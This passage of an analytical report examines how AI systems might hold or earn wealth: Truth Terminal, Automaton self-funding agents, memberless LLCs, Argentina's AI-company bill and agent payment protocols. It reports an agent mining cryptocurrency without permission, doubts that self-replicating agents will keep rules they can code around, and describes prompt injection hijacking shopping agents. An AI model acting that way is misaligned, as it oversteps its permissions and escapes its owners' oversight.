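The wealth was also fragile. GOAT's total market value later settled at around $80 million, more than 90% below its peak. If everything in the wallet had fallen as far, $66 million would have become about $5 million. Selling at the peak would have been difficult too, because a large sale of a memecoin drives down its price. In January 2025 Ayrey and a finance committee sold some of the bot's Fartcoin, another memecoin, privately to an anonymous buyer to avoid disturbing the market, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange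 trading of FARTCOIN* (2025).

The bot didn't legally hold any of this. People had set up its wallet for it, according to the crypto data firm Arkham (2024). CryptoRank reports that a review found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. Existing law treated the coins as his personal property, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*.

This could have been expensive for Ayrey. If, for example, a tax office counted $50 million of donated coins as income and taxed them at 30%, he would owe $15 million in ordinary money, even if the coins had since lost most of their value. According to CryptoRank, his lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving him with a huge tax bill on paper wealth.

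Ayrey responded by announcing a foundation in January 2025 to manage the wallet and the intellectual property. Walker calls it the Truth Collective and describes it as a future non-profit that will own these assets until the law lets AIs own property. Ayrey's long-term goal is for Truth Terminal to "own itself". Until then, a foundation gives the money a legal owner other than Ayrey, but people still have to run the foundation.

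Ayrey is an attentive owner who approves the bot's posts and decided on the Fartcoin sale with the finance committee. By that standard, the AI hardly controls the coins. But he also asks the bot what it wants and tries to carry it out. "I can't cheat. I have to let it tweet," he told Walker. An AI can influence how money is used without having the key to a wallet if the person who has the key is inclined to do what it asks, so an attentive owner is a safeguard only if they are willing to refuse.

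### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton*, a 2026 project with the slogan "If it cannot pay, it stops existing", is free software for an agent meant to run day to day without its owner. The agent is supposed to fund, improve and copy itself with "no human operator required".

COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a critical analysis, describes how an AI agent is meant to support itself. The agent creates its own cryptocurrency wallet and looks for paid work. It pays for servers and AI models in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually a dollar. It can rewrite its own code while it runs. If it does well enough, it starts "child" agents, which inherit its rules but develop their own strategies. An agent that can't cover its costs loses its computing power.

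The rules require the agent to earn money through honest work. COAI Research doubts that an agent about to run out of money will comply, because it could interpret words such as "harm" and "genuine value" to suit itself. The software forbids the agent to edit the rules, but the agent can modify much of the code around them.

The evidence that these agents earn anything is thin. The project's founder, Sigil Wen, said in February 2026 that thousands of them were already running and competing for revenue in prediction markets and online software, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). Some used up $1,000 in server credit within minutes, but that is a figure for spending, and COAI Research gives no earnings figures either. An agent that spent $1,000 every ten minutes would have to take in $144,000 a day to break even, while the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial found no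 customers in three days.

An agent's survival also doesn't show that it earns enough to cover its costs. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, is written in the voice of Fortune Cat, an agent that has run for over 230 hours on Conway's servers and pays for its own computing. Even if an AI really wrote the post, that is less than ten days. An agent that starts with $1,000 and costs a dollar an hour can last almost six weeks without earning anything. Wen has also written that he bought more servers to make room for more agents, so the number of agents partly reflects his own investment.

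Anyone can look up the payments into an Ethereum wallet, so outsiders could check some of this by comparing an agent's total receipts with its spending. They would have trouble telling customers' payments from owners', though. Somebody who wanted an agent to look successful could pay it from a second wallet, and the Grok agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial paid itself $5.

Who owns an Automaton depends on what its creator does after starting it. The creator has full rights to inspect the agent's records but no duty to use them, so the owner could be attentive or absent. Absence is more likely when the agent starts child agents, because the creator then has more records to read. If an agent starts three others and each of those starts three more, there are thirteen sets. A few generations later, it might be hard to say who the owner is, which is close to what Cowen had in mind.

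Even a profitable agent on Conway's servers would reach only the second of the four levels that Qu and colleagues describe, because Conway could still switch it off. An Alibaba-affiliated team's agent obtained resources without being told to, but it did so by mining cryptocurrency without permission, which isn't lawful earning.

### Companies with one employee

The AI agents that most plausibly help earn real sales income work for people who run companies alone. The payments company Stripe reports that the number of solo founders earning over $1 million more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026). The number earning over $5 million nearly tripled, as did the number earning over $10 million.

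Stripe's data is better evidence than a founder's own claims, because a payments company can see what customers pay. But growth rates don't show how common such companies are, since a number triples whether it goes from 100 to 300 or from 10,000 to 30,000. They also leave out the founders who tried the same thing and failed. If Stripe counted only its own clients, some of the increase may come from growth in its client base. Stripe also doesn't attribute all of the growth to AI.

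One of these founders is Claire Vo, whose company ChatPRD makes an AI tool for planning software products. It has over 100,000 users, and Vo says she is its only full-time human employee. She has nine AI agents, including Sam, which answers sales enquiries, and Polly, which manages her calendar.

ChatPRD shows that a company can serve a great many people with very few staff, but not that an AI can run one. Its agents do useful jobs such as answering enquiries and arranging meetings, but those jobs don't include deciding what to sell or what to charge. Vo, the owner, pays close attention to the business. The company has also benefited from growing demand for AI tools, because it sells one. A solo founder who sells garden furniture might get much less out of nine agents.

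Still, a company like this could quite easily become an AI-operated business. It already has customers, a bank account and agents with information about how it works, which is most of what the agents in the field trials lacked. Suppose its founder lets one agent approve refunds, another buy advertising and a third adjust prices, then takes a year off. The company keeps its name, tax number and customers while its owner is absent, and if sales hold up, the founder may see no reason to return soon.

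For pessimists, this is a more plausible beginning than an agent with $1,000 and an idea. The weak point is that a founder who owns a company making $5 million a year will probably want to spend some of that money.

### Agents that manage savings

*People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026) reports that some people already let AI agents, with names such as Alex, Sarah and Elena, invest real money for them. The article's headline includes the phrase "without lifting a finger", which suggests that these investors don't supervise their agents closely.

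The agent starts with money its owner earned another way, and a rising balance is evidence of skill only if it beats an index fund. Few of the real-money accounts that Barton and colleagues studied made a profit.

But agents don't need skill to control a lot of wealth this way. If a million people each handed over $10,000, agents would manage $10 billion without having sold anything. Many of those accounts would run on the same few models and might well make the same trades, as Barton and colleagues observed. That could move prices, and it is probably a more immediate worry than any one agent getting rich.

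How much this control matters depends on what the agent may do with the money. If it can only buy and sell shares, it can't rent servers or hire people. The account stays in the customer's name, and she can revoke the agent's access. Even a customer who never reads her statements is likely to notice a heavy loss, but she is much less likely to notice that her agent favours certain companies for its own reasons as long as the balance keeps rising.

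### AI music on Deezer

The French music-streaming service Deezer has figures for a whole market, including the failures. Since January 2025 it has used software to detect fully AI-generated songs. The early figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The later ones come from Deezer's own announcements, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

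| Date | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | About 10% |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| Later in 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over 50% at the peak |

In October 2026 Deezer was still receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, and they made up more than half of uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Yet they accounted for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Streaming fraud usually means using fake accounts to play songs repeatedly and collecting the royalties.

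If 85% of AI-track streams are fraudulent, genuine streams of AI tracks make up roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. If Deezer divided €100 million in royalties equally among genuine streams, AI tracks would receive between about €160,000 and €490,000. Deezer detected over 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, so the average track would get about a cent at most.

A few people could be making good money even though the average is one cent, since a handful of popular songs could take most of the total. But the low average does show that producing a lot of something doesn't mean selling much of it, as did the online businesses in the field trials.

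Deezer attributes the low share of listening to its decision to keep AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so demand may be higher than the figures suggest. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is not much, but it means AI music reaches ordinary listeners.

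Most of these listeners don't know they are hearing AI music. In the same survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained none. In a blind test the year before, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. Deezer identified the music with a tool it had built to detect traces that AI models leave in the sound, which are usually too faint for people to hear.

Deezer says the tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 uploads a day, about 180 would get through. The real number could be higher, because Deezer acknowledged in 2025 that the tool recognised songs only from certain generators and that people could get around it (Michigan Public, 2025). Deezer says the tool has since become better at catching songs from unfamiliar generators. But any AI song it fails to recognise is counted as human, so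 nobody can work out the number of misses from the tool's results alone. Deezer also sells the tool to other companies, which gives it a reason to present the tool favourably.

Deezer found a large volume of AI music on its service and limited what it could earn without needing a court or a new law, which gives the optimists some reassurance. It pays nothing for fraudulent streams, and in July 2026 it said it would delete AI tracks that people used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) reports stricter rules at other services: Tidal pays no royalties on AI songs, and Bandcamp bans them. An AI whose income depends on a few platforms could lose most of it if they changed their rules.

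This is only limited reassurance, because the tool detects AI-made music, not AI-run businesses. Most of the uploaders may well be people who generate songs and choose where to sell them themselves. An AI could also run a record label that sells only human musicians' work, and the tool would not detect it. And if an uploader is an AI, the sound of a song doesn't show whether it has an owner who supervises it, an owner who doesn't, or no owner at all.

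Fraud on other streaming services shows how spreading income thinly can help to hide it. Michael Smith, a North Carolina man, used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs and had thousands of fake accounts play them. He used so many songs because the services would have noticed huge numbers of streams for a single one. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 and must forfeit $8 million, according to The Washington Times (2026). That is at most $40 a song, assuming he made at least 200,000.

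Smith's crime was faking the listeners. If an AI-operated label had as many songs and real people played each of them a little, there would be no fraud. Deezer might tag the songs as AI-generated and stop recommending them, but it would still pay the royalties.

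## What company and property law allows

If an AI ran a record label, the royalties would belong to the person or company that owned the label. AI systems are not legal persons, so the law attributes what they earn and owe to somebody else. Since 2014, lawyers have argued about whether an AI could get around this by running a company that no human controls.

### Who answers for an AI's acts

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind the principal to contracts. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, because US law requires both agent and principal to be persons, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. It does so even when a program goes wrong in a way neither its designer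 nor its user expected.

If an AI that runs a newsletter rents servers for three years, the newsletter's owner owes the rent, even though she never saw the contract. She also owns whatever the newsletter earns. If she has put the newsletter into a company, the company owes the rent and owns the income, and she normally risks only what she invested.

Air Canada tried to avoid this rule after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea, held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

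Customers and suppliers also need to know that their contracts with an AI will be enforceable. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, written in the 1990s to make contracts formed by simple automated systems enforceable. Scholz (2018) warns that courts could read the act as validating every contract an algorithm makes, just because the contract is electronic. She finds much weaker support for such contracts in ordinary contract law, and thinks that reading would invite fraud and make companies less accountable for their algorithms.

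All of this assumes that someone can trace an AI's act to a person, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identification. They think the law also needs "thick" identification, which means telling one AI apart from another and following it over time, because people can't fully control their AIs. The default rule involves only thin identification, and it doesn't help if there is no person to trace the act to.

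### A company with no members

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that cryptocurrency already let software do business on its own account, and that a company could give it a legal existence to match. He had in mind the limited liability company (LLC), a US form whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like. They do so in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

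1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and any equipment to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The program still has no rights, but the company can own property, make contracts and sue, and the program's decisions count as the company's. Bayern mentions an online broker for computing power as a business that a simple program could run. A court can rule against a defendant who doesn't answer, so he suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

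Nobody disputes that one person can own an LLC or that an LLC can own software. The dispute is over whether the company can continue after its founder leaves. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, thinks courts would not allow it. According to Bayern, he relies largely on definitions. New York's statute describes an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member would no longer be an LLC. Statutes based on a widely used model act refer to companies run by members or managers, which seems to assume that a company has at least one of either.

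Bayern replies that legislators don't use definitions to decide when a company ends. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and under another section of the same law, an LLC can survive the loss of its last member. Virginia's law provides for an LLC that has no members when it is formed. The model act defines a member-managed company as any company that isn't manager-managed, so the two categories cover every possible LLC.

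These are good answers to the definitions, but they establish only that an LLC can go without members for a time. New York and the model act both set a time limit for finding a new member. Bayern calls this limit a default, meaning the operating agreement can change it. But a judge might well hesitate to enforce an agreement about how long a company lasts once everyone who made the agreement has left. Virginia sets no such limit, so it is a better place to try running an LLC without members.

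Scherer objects more broadly that judges would find the result too strange to accept, even if the statute's wording permits it. Bayern points out that one-person companies, now common, also once looked like an abuse of a loophole. But a one-person company still has a person whom a judge can order into court, so removing that last person is a much bigger change than removing her partners.

### Members without power

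Bayern proposes other methods in case courts require an LLC to have members. For example, a founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. This method is of little use to traditional US corporations, which can't legally vote their own shares when they hold them through a company they control. LLC statutes usually contain no such rule.

Another method keeps human members but makes it practically impossible for them to act. Suppose a founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, and the operating agreement requires 990 members to approve any change. The founder pays 20 of them a little more to promise to always vote no. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the program stays in charge. Four friends could get the same result for less money by agreeing that only a unanimous vote can overrule the program.

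The friends' arrangement would become less stable as the company grew richer. Four people who leave a program alone while it has $5,000 may feel differently when it has $50 million, and if they agree, they can overrule it and share the money. Even if they had signed contracts promising not to interfere, they would then control the company that could sue them. Strangers would find it harder to organise, but a fortune would give them, or a lawyer, a reason to try.

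Courts can also dissolve a deadlocked LLC if a member asks. Bayern notes that they rarely do, because they dislike destroying productive businesses and taking sides between blameless owners. But that reluctance comes from disputes between people, and a judge might find it easier to take sides between 1,000 members and a program.

Only one state would have to accept one of these methods, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal management. This helps Bayern's side of the argument, since Scherer has to be right about every state. But the rule doesn't require a bank in another state to open an account. If the bank asked who the beneficial owner was, a company without members would have no human owner to name.

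The founder could invent a member. Bayern observes that operating agreements are private, so outsiders would rarely discover a false member or a forbidden clause. He is probably right that this would be hard to stop in practice, and Scherer seems to agree. But a business that lies to its bank about who owns it is no longer lawful, so this argument is about enforcement, not about what the law permits.

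Bayern says in Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that such companies "already work today", though he concedes that everything in law is open to dispute. His argument rests on how courts should read the statutes. Until a court rules on one of these companies, a founder who relied on that reading would risk everything the company owned.

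### Algorithmic entities

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) builds on Bayern's reading of the law and is horrified by it. He calls a company or other legal entity with no human controllers an "algorithmic entity", and argues that algorithms could lawfully have sole control not only of LLCs but of most kinds of legal entity in most countries. An entity could quickly move to another jurisdiction to avoid a regulator, and governments, particularly in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register.

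LoPucki blames competition between states. Companies pay fees to the state that charters them and can choose any state, so a state that asks questions companies don't want to answer loses business. He argues that company law determines who can hide inside a company and how much the public can find out about it. He therefore rejects the usual defence of this system, which is that it affects only shareholders and managers, who have chosen to take part.

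LoPucki argues that a company gives an algorithm a name under which it can trade and accumulate wealth without customers knowing what controls the company. The algorithm could also set up more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison a program, but this has little bearing on lawful business, where the lack of a body is mostly a nuisance, as the sign-up checks in the field trials showed.

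The business side of LoPucki's argument has held up less well. In 2018 he reported that most commentators thought programs as sophisticated as the best Go programs could run profitable companies. Eight years later, all fifteen online businesses in Andon Labs' trial lost money despite using far better models. If his legal analysis is correct, the law allowed AI-run companies long before AIs could run them well.

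An ordinary LLC with an absent owner gives an AI almost as much freedom as a memberless one, without requiring a court to accept an unusual legal theory. But the absent owner could return, which can't happen in a memberless company. Bayern's scheme therefore matters much more for letting an AI keep money permanently than for letting it start earning.

### Argentina's bill

At the end of May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace its 1972 companies act with one that provides for AI-run companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, describes a "non-human corporation" that could sign contracts and hold assets, with or without human shareholders. She adds that its most autonomous form would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

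The government's draft of 28 May, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), differs from this description in several ways. It creates two easily confused entities. An automated company is run by software or robots. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) has rules built into a computer protocol, often on a blockchain, and its members typically hold digital tokens instead of shares. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, distinguished between the two when he presented the bill to senators, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*.

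An automated company is an ordinary company that does business through algorithms or AI agents and needs no human workers for its normal operations. Article 1 of the draft defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a business, so an automated company would still have at least one shareholder. That shareholder could be another company. The law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, notes that single-member companies could own shares in other single-member companies.

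The company would have to declare its automation in its articles and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. Anyone who received an invoice would then know that the business was automated, which partly answers the pessimists' complaint that records list a human owner and leave out the AI. But many AI-operated businesses wouldn't need the label because they have employees, such as Andon Market, which employs shop assistants, or a software company with one employee and nine agents. The article also sets no penalty for leaving the word out.

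If an automated company's AI harms someone, the company pays from its own assets. Its directors may use AI to make decisions, but they remain responsible for configuring and supervising it. They are liable only if they were at fault, so a director who set sensible limits and checked the results wouldn't have to pay for an unexpected mistake. An absent director would be in breach of her duty to supervise, but nobody has a reason to sue her if the customers are satisfied. The company could have a claim against her for the breach, but if she is also the only shareholder, she would have to bring it against herself.

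The DAO is the more autonomous form. The draft requires its founding document to identify a promoter, who sets the DAO up, and a legal representative, but not members. The promoter doesn't have to be a member. These provisions are the text's best support for the claim that shareholders are optional, although the general definition of a company still applies to DAOs wherever it is compatible with their special rules.

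The promoter has unlimited liability only for debts from setting up and registering the DAO, such as a notary's fees. Once the DAO is registered, it takes over those debts and the promoter is free of them. The promoter may not have to be human, because the draft refers to the promoter only as a "person", while it specifies a "human person" for the legal representative.

The representative signs whatever needs a human signature and is liable for intentional harm, abuse of power, or breaches of the law, the articles or instructions. For everything else, including harm that the protocol causes automatically, people can claim only against the DAO's assets. Shareholders and managers of an ordinary company usually don't pay its debts either, but in a DAO there may be no person who made the decision that caused the loss.

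### Who must be identifiable

The anti-money-laundering clauses are stricter than the rules on liability. A DAO's protocol must prevent anyone who hasn't passed identity checks from acquiring or transferring a stake, and must keep each stake linked to its holder's identity at all times. The registry can refuse or cancel the registration of a DAO that doesn't meet these requirements. If the protocol isn't running when the DAO registers, its founders have six months to get the identity system working.

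The DAO must also have a technical means of answering official requests about its beneficial owners. If the money-laundering law covers its business, it must register with Argentina's financial intelligence unit and appoint one of its human representatives as compliance officer. Another article, which applies to companies generally, forbids people from lending their names to hidden shareholders. It is unclear whether this would cover someone who held shares on behalf of an AI, since an AI can't legally be a shareholder.

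Under these rules, the authorities would learn a lot about who owns a DAO but very little about how it makes decisions. Inspectors would need a court order to examine parts of the protocol that are trade secrets or protected intellectual property, so an honest DAO could give the state a complete list of its members and still keep the reasons for its spending private.

### The debate in Argentina

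Sturzenegger told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

*Milei's proposal for companies without human staff* (ECIJA, 2026) quotes the lawyer Mauricio París, who thinks that full legal personality for entities without consciousness, morality or the capacity to suffer would be "a surrender of the law to technology". But ordinary companies have none of these qualities and have had legal personality for centuries, and the draft gives legal personality to the company, not to the AI. The objection is stronger as a point about deterrence, because an algorithm can't feel shame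 or fear prison as the people who run an ordinary company can.

Others worry about the registries. One province's senate passed a motion, Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*, defending provincial powers that it thought the bill might infringe, and cited several articles on company registration. A rival bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title includes "human responsibility".

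The Senate committee took up the government's bill again on 11 August, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. Specialists gave the committee conflicting advice at a hearing on 19 August, as La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports. By then the government had decided to change the bill. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person, which rules out a company with no human or corporate participant.

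El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) gives two versions of this change. Bullrich spoke of responsible "physical" people, meaning humans, but she also said that the management should include at least one legal entity competent to control the automated systems. If a legal entity is enough, a company with few assets could answer for another company. The May draft guards against this by requiring a company that acts as a director to appoint a human to do the work, and by making both liable for what that human does. It also bars DAOs from being directors. The value of the August change depends on whether these rules stay in the final text.

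The bill was still in the Senate committee on 20 August 2026. Under the May draft, the law would take effect 180 days after publication, so no Argentine company could operate under it before 2027.

### American bans and American DAOs

Several US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho declared in 2022 that artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment shall not be granted personhood. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

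These laws would stop an AI from opening a bank account in its own name, which it already couldn't do. They have much less effect on Bayern's scheme, which relies on the company being a legal person and doesn't require the AI to be one. A judge might still cite them as evidence that the legislature wanted humans in charge, which would support Scherer's argument that courts should refuse to recognise a memberless company.

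Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. An operating agreement that put a program in charge would likely conflict with the bill. A human director who approved everything the program recommended would probably comply, since she would still hold the office.

Some states also allow software to partly run a company. Vermont created a legal form for blockchain-based LLCs in 2018. Wyoming's DAO law, as the legislature passed it in 2021, let founders choose between management by members and management by an algorithm, provided that someone could update the underlying code. Tennessee offered a similar choice in 2022. In 2024, Wyoming added a non-profit form that requires at least 100 members. Utah's DAO law doesn't contradict the state's ban on AI personhood, because the DAO law gives legal personality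 to an organisation rather than to an AI system.

Legislators wrote DAO laws mainly for groups of people who want to make decisions by voting with tokens. An AI could use one of the legal forms these laws create, but it would gain little over an ordinary LLC with an inattentive owner, and the word "DAO" in its name might make a bank more cautious.

People who run a DAO without choosing a legal form risk being personally liable for its debts. After thieves stole cryptocurrency from users of the bZx protocol, the victims sued people connected with the DAO behind it. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership, which would make its partners personally liable. The ruling came early in the case and didn't settle who had to pay, but it suggests that a court will look for the people behind an organisation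 run by code rather than readily accept that nobody is responsible.

### Britain, the European Union and the registries

The Companies Act 2006 requires every British company to have at least one human director, which rules out a company directed only by AI. In July 2025, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a paper that discussed legal personality for AI as a possible answer to cases where no person is liable for harm an AI causes, but made no recommendation.

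The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". By 2020 it had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. Since then the EU has placed duties on the companies that make and use AI. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for AI, but a revised directive on defective products expressly includes software. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and lets a victim claim against the manufacturer without anyone having to decide whether the AI is a person.

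Statutes set out what a founder may do, but how much anyone checks depends on the registry. Under the American model act, an LLC files a certificate with little more than its name, its address and an agent who can receive legal papers. The operating agreement stays private, so a clerk would not see a clause that hands every decision to a program. A 2021 federal law required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

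Argentina's draft would let anyone read a company's registry file for free, but the file would not include accounts or other financial information. An automated company could use a simplified form that the registry must approve within 24 hours if the paperwork is in order. That leaves the registry little time to ask who will supervise the AI, and the draft forbids registries from adding their own conditions.

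Since November 2025, Britain has required new company directors to verify their identity, usually with a passport or driving licence. This makes it harder to register an invented director for an AI-run company, but a real director who has handed all her decisions to an AI would still pass the check.

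## Payment systems for AI agents and the person behind the account

Banks check identity more thoroughly than most company registries do. Bank transfers, cards and other conventional payment systems all require an identified person or company behind an AI agent. But the check happens when the account opens and establishes who owns the business, which may reveal little about who runs it. Newer systems built for agents add proof that somebody authorised a purchase. Only a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the agent holds can be set up without identifying a person.

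### Opening a business account

Suppose the newsletter's owner applies for a business account at a US bank. The bank collects the company's name, address and tax number and confirms that the company exists. Under a rule FinCEN adopted in 2016, the bank must then identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person with significant responsibility for managing it. The newsletter's owner is both, so she gives her own name, address, date of birth and Social Security number.

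The requirement to name a manager is a serious obstacle for the memberless companies that Bayern proposed, because the bank couldn't open an account without a human manager to put on the form. The lack of members wouldn't make such a company stand out, since plenty of ordinary companies have no owner with as much as 25%.

An absent owner, by contrast, can truthfully name herself as the manager, because she has the power to overrule the AI even if she never uses it. Banks also have to understand what an account is for, so her bank will probably ask what the newsletter sells and how much she expects it to earn. The bank could also ask whether an AI makes the decisions, but the rule doesn't require it to.

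Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that an agent cannot meet these requirements on its own, and that even a shell company or a trust would still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. That is right, but the human's role can be small. Tally's owner set up the accounts because they involved what Running Unattended calls "bank-side things an AI legally can't do", then left Tally to choose what to build and what to charge.

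### One card payment, step by step

Now suppose a new subscriber pays $10 for the newsletter by card:

1. She enters her card number on the checkout page of a payment processor, such as Stripe, which handles card payments for the newsletter.
2. The processor sends the charge through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the subscriber's bank.
3. Her bank checks that she has the money, looks for signs of fraud and approves the charge.
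4. The processor keeps a fee and passes the rest to the newsletter's bank account, usually within a few days.

All the identity checks happened before the payment. The subscriber's bank identified her when she opened her account. The processor identified the newsletter's company and the people behind it before letting them accept cards, and the newsletter's bank also identified them. An AI may have chosen the stories, set the price and designed the checkout page, but nothing in the payment shows that.

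Spending works much the same way. When the AI rents a server, it enters the company's debit card number, and the hosting company can't tell from the number whether a person or a program typed it. Agents in the field trials bought advertising with ordinary cards. An AI-operated business therefore doesn't need a payment system designed for agents.

### Google's signed mandates

Payment systems for AI agents exist mainly because shops and card companies worry that a shopping agent will buy something its user never wanted. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for passwordless sign-in, adopted it the following April as a starting point for a common standard.

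AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* centers on the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has approved. If anyone alters it, the signature no longer matches. One mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy. Another goes to the companies that handle the payment and covers how much the agent may spend and from which card or account.

If the user is present, she simply approves the final basket. The process is more elaborate if she wants the agent to buy something while she is away. Suppose she wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000:

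1. The agent tells her what it thinks she wants. It drafts "open" mandates, which list her conditions but don't yet refer to a particular purchase.
2. A screen with no language model behind it shows her the conditions. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They contain the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
3. She goes to bed. When the tickets go on sale, the shop sends the agent a signed offer.
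4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that offer and sends them along with the open ones.
5. The shop checks that the tickets meet her conditions, and the company that holds her card details checks the amount. Both must do this with ordinary code and not with a language model. If they can't confirm that a condition is met, they refuse the purchase or ask her to approve it herself.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page hijacks an agent, so they treat every language model as a possible attacker. Somebody might trick the agent into buying bad seats, but the payment companies would reject a charge of $5,000. This design is sensible because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to trust the agent.

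The signatures prove that the user approved certain limits on a certain date, but not that she still remembers doing so. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the agent should have finished its task, and the example mandates in the documentation last an hour. But an expiry date is optional, and a payment mandate can also allow repeated use, such as one payment a month for a year within a total budget. If the user signs such a mandate in January and stops keeping track in February, the December payment is still valid.

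AP2's documentation describes mandates as long-lived and recommends that agents give users a way to manage active ones. It also calls notifications important for keeping users in control. However, a shop that receives a valid mandate cannot tell whether the agent followed these recommendations.

AP2 also divides the evidence to protect privacy. The shop learns what the agent bought, the payment companies learn the price, and each sees only the conditions that apply to that purchase. A shared code links the two halves, so the parties can combine them in a dispute. But someone would have to collect records from many shops and payment companies, or get them from the agent's operator, to find out what an agent bought over a year.

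A more important gap for AI-controlled wealth is that AP2's safeguards concern the buyer, while an AI that gets rich through business does so mostly by selling. The protocol explicitly allows a language model to act for the merchant. A shop whose owner hasn't looked at it for two years can accept a valid mandate, and the buyer's signature doesn't show who runs the shop.

### One-time permissions from OpenAI and Stripe

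Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Stripe also launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It let people buy from US Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and the companies planned to add more than a million merchants on Shopify, which hosts online shops.

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a simpler method than AP2's. When a user buys something, OpenAI sends her card details to the seller's payment processor, along with the seller's identity, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a token, a stand-in for the card number that works only within those limits. OpenAI passes the token to the seller, who charges it. The specification accepts only one-time permissions, so a user can't give standing permission for future purchases. OpenAI isn't the seller, and the merchant and its processor remain responsible for legal compliance.

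Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes its version of the token, which belongs to the Stripe account of the agent's operator. The operator can cancel it at any time. Sellers can see risk scores, including the likelihood that a bot is using the token. That warning is odd in a system meant for software buyers, and it shows that fraud controls still treat automation itself as suspicious. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's site, any agent can use a checkout that supports the protocol, but sellers can reject particular agents or transactions.

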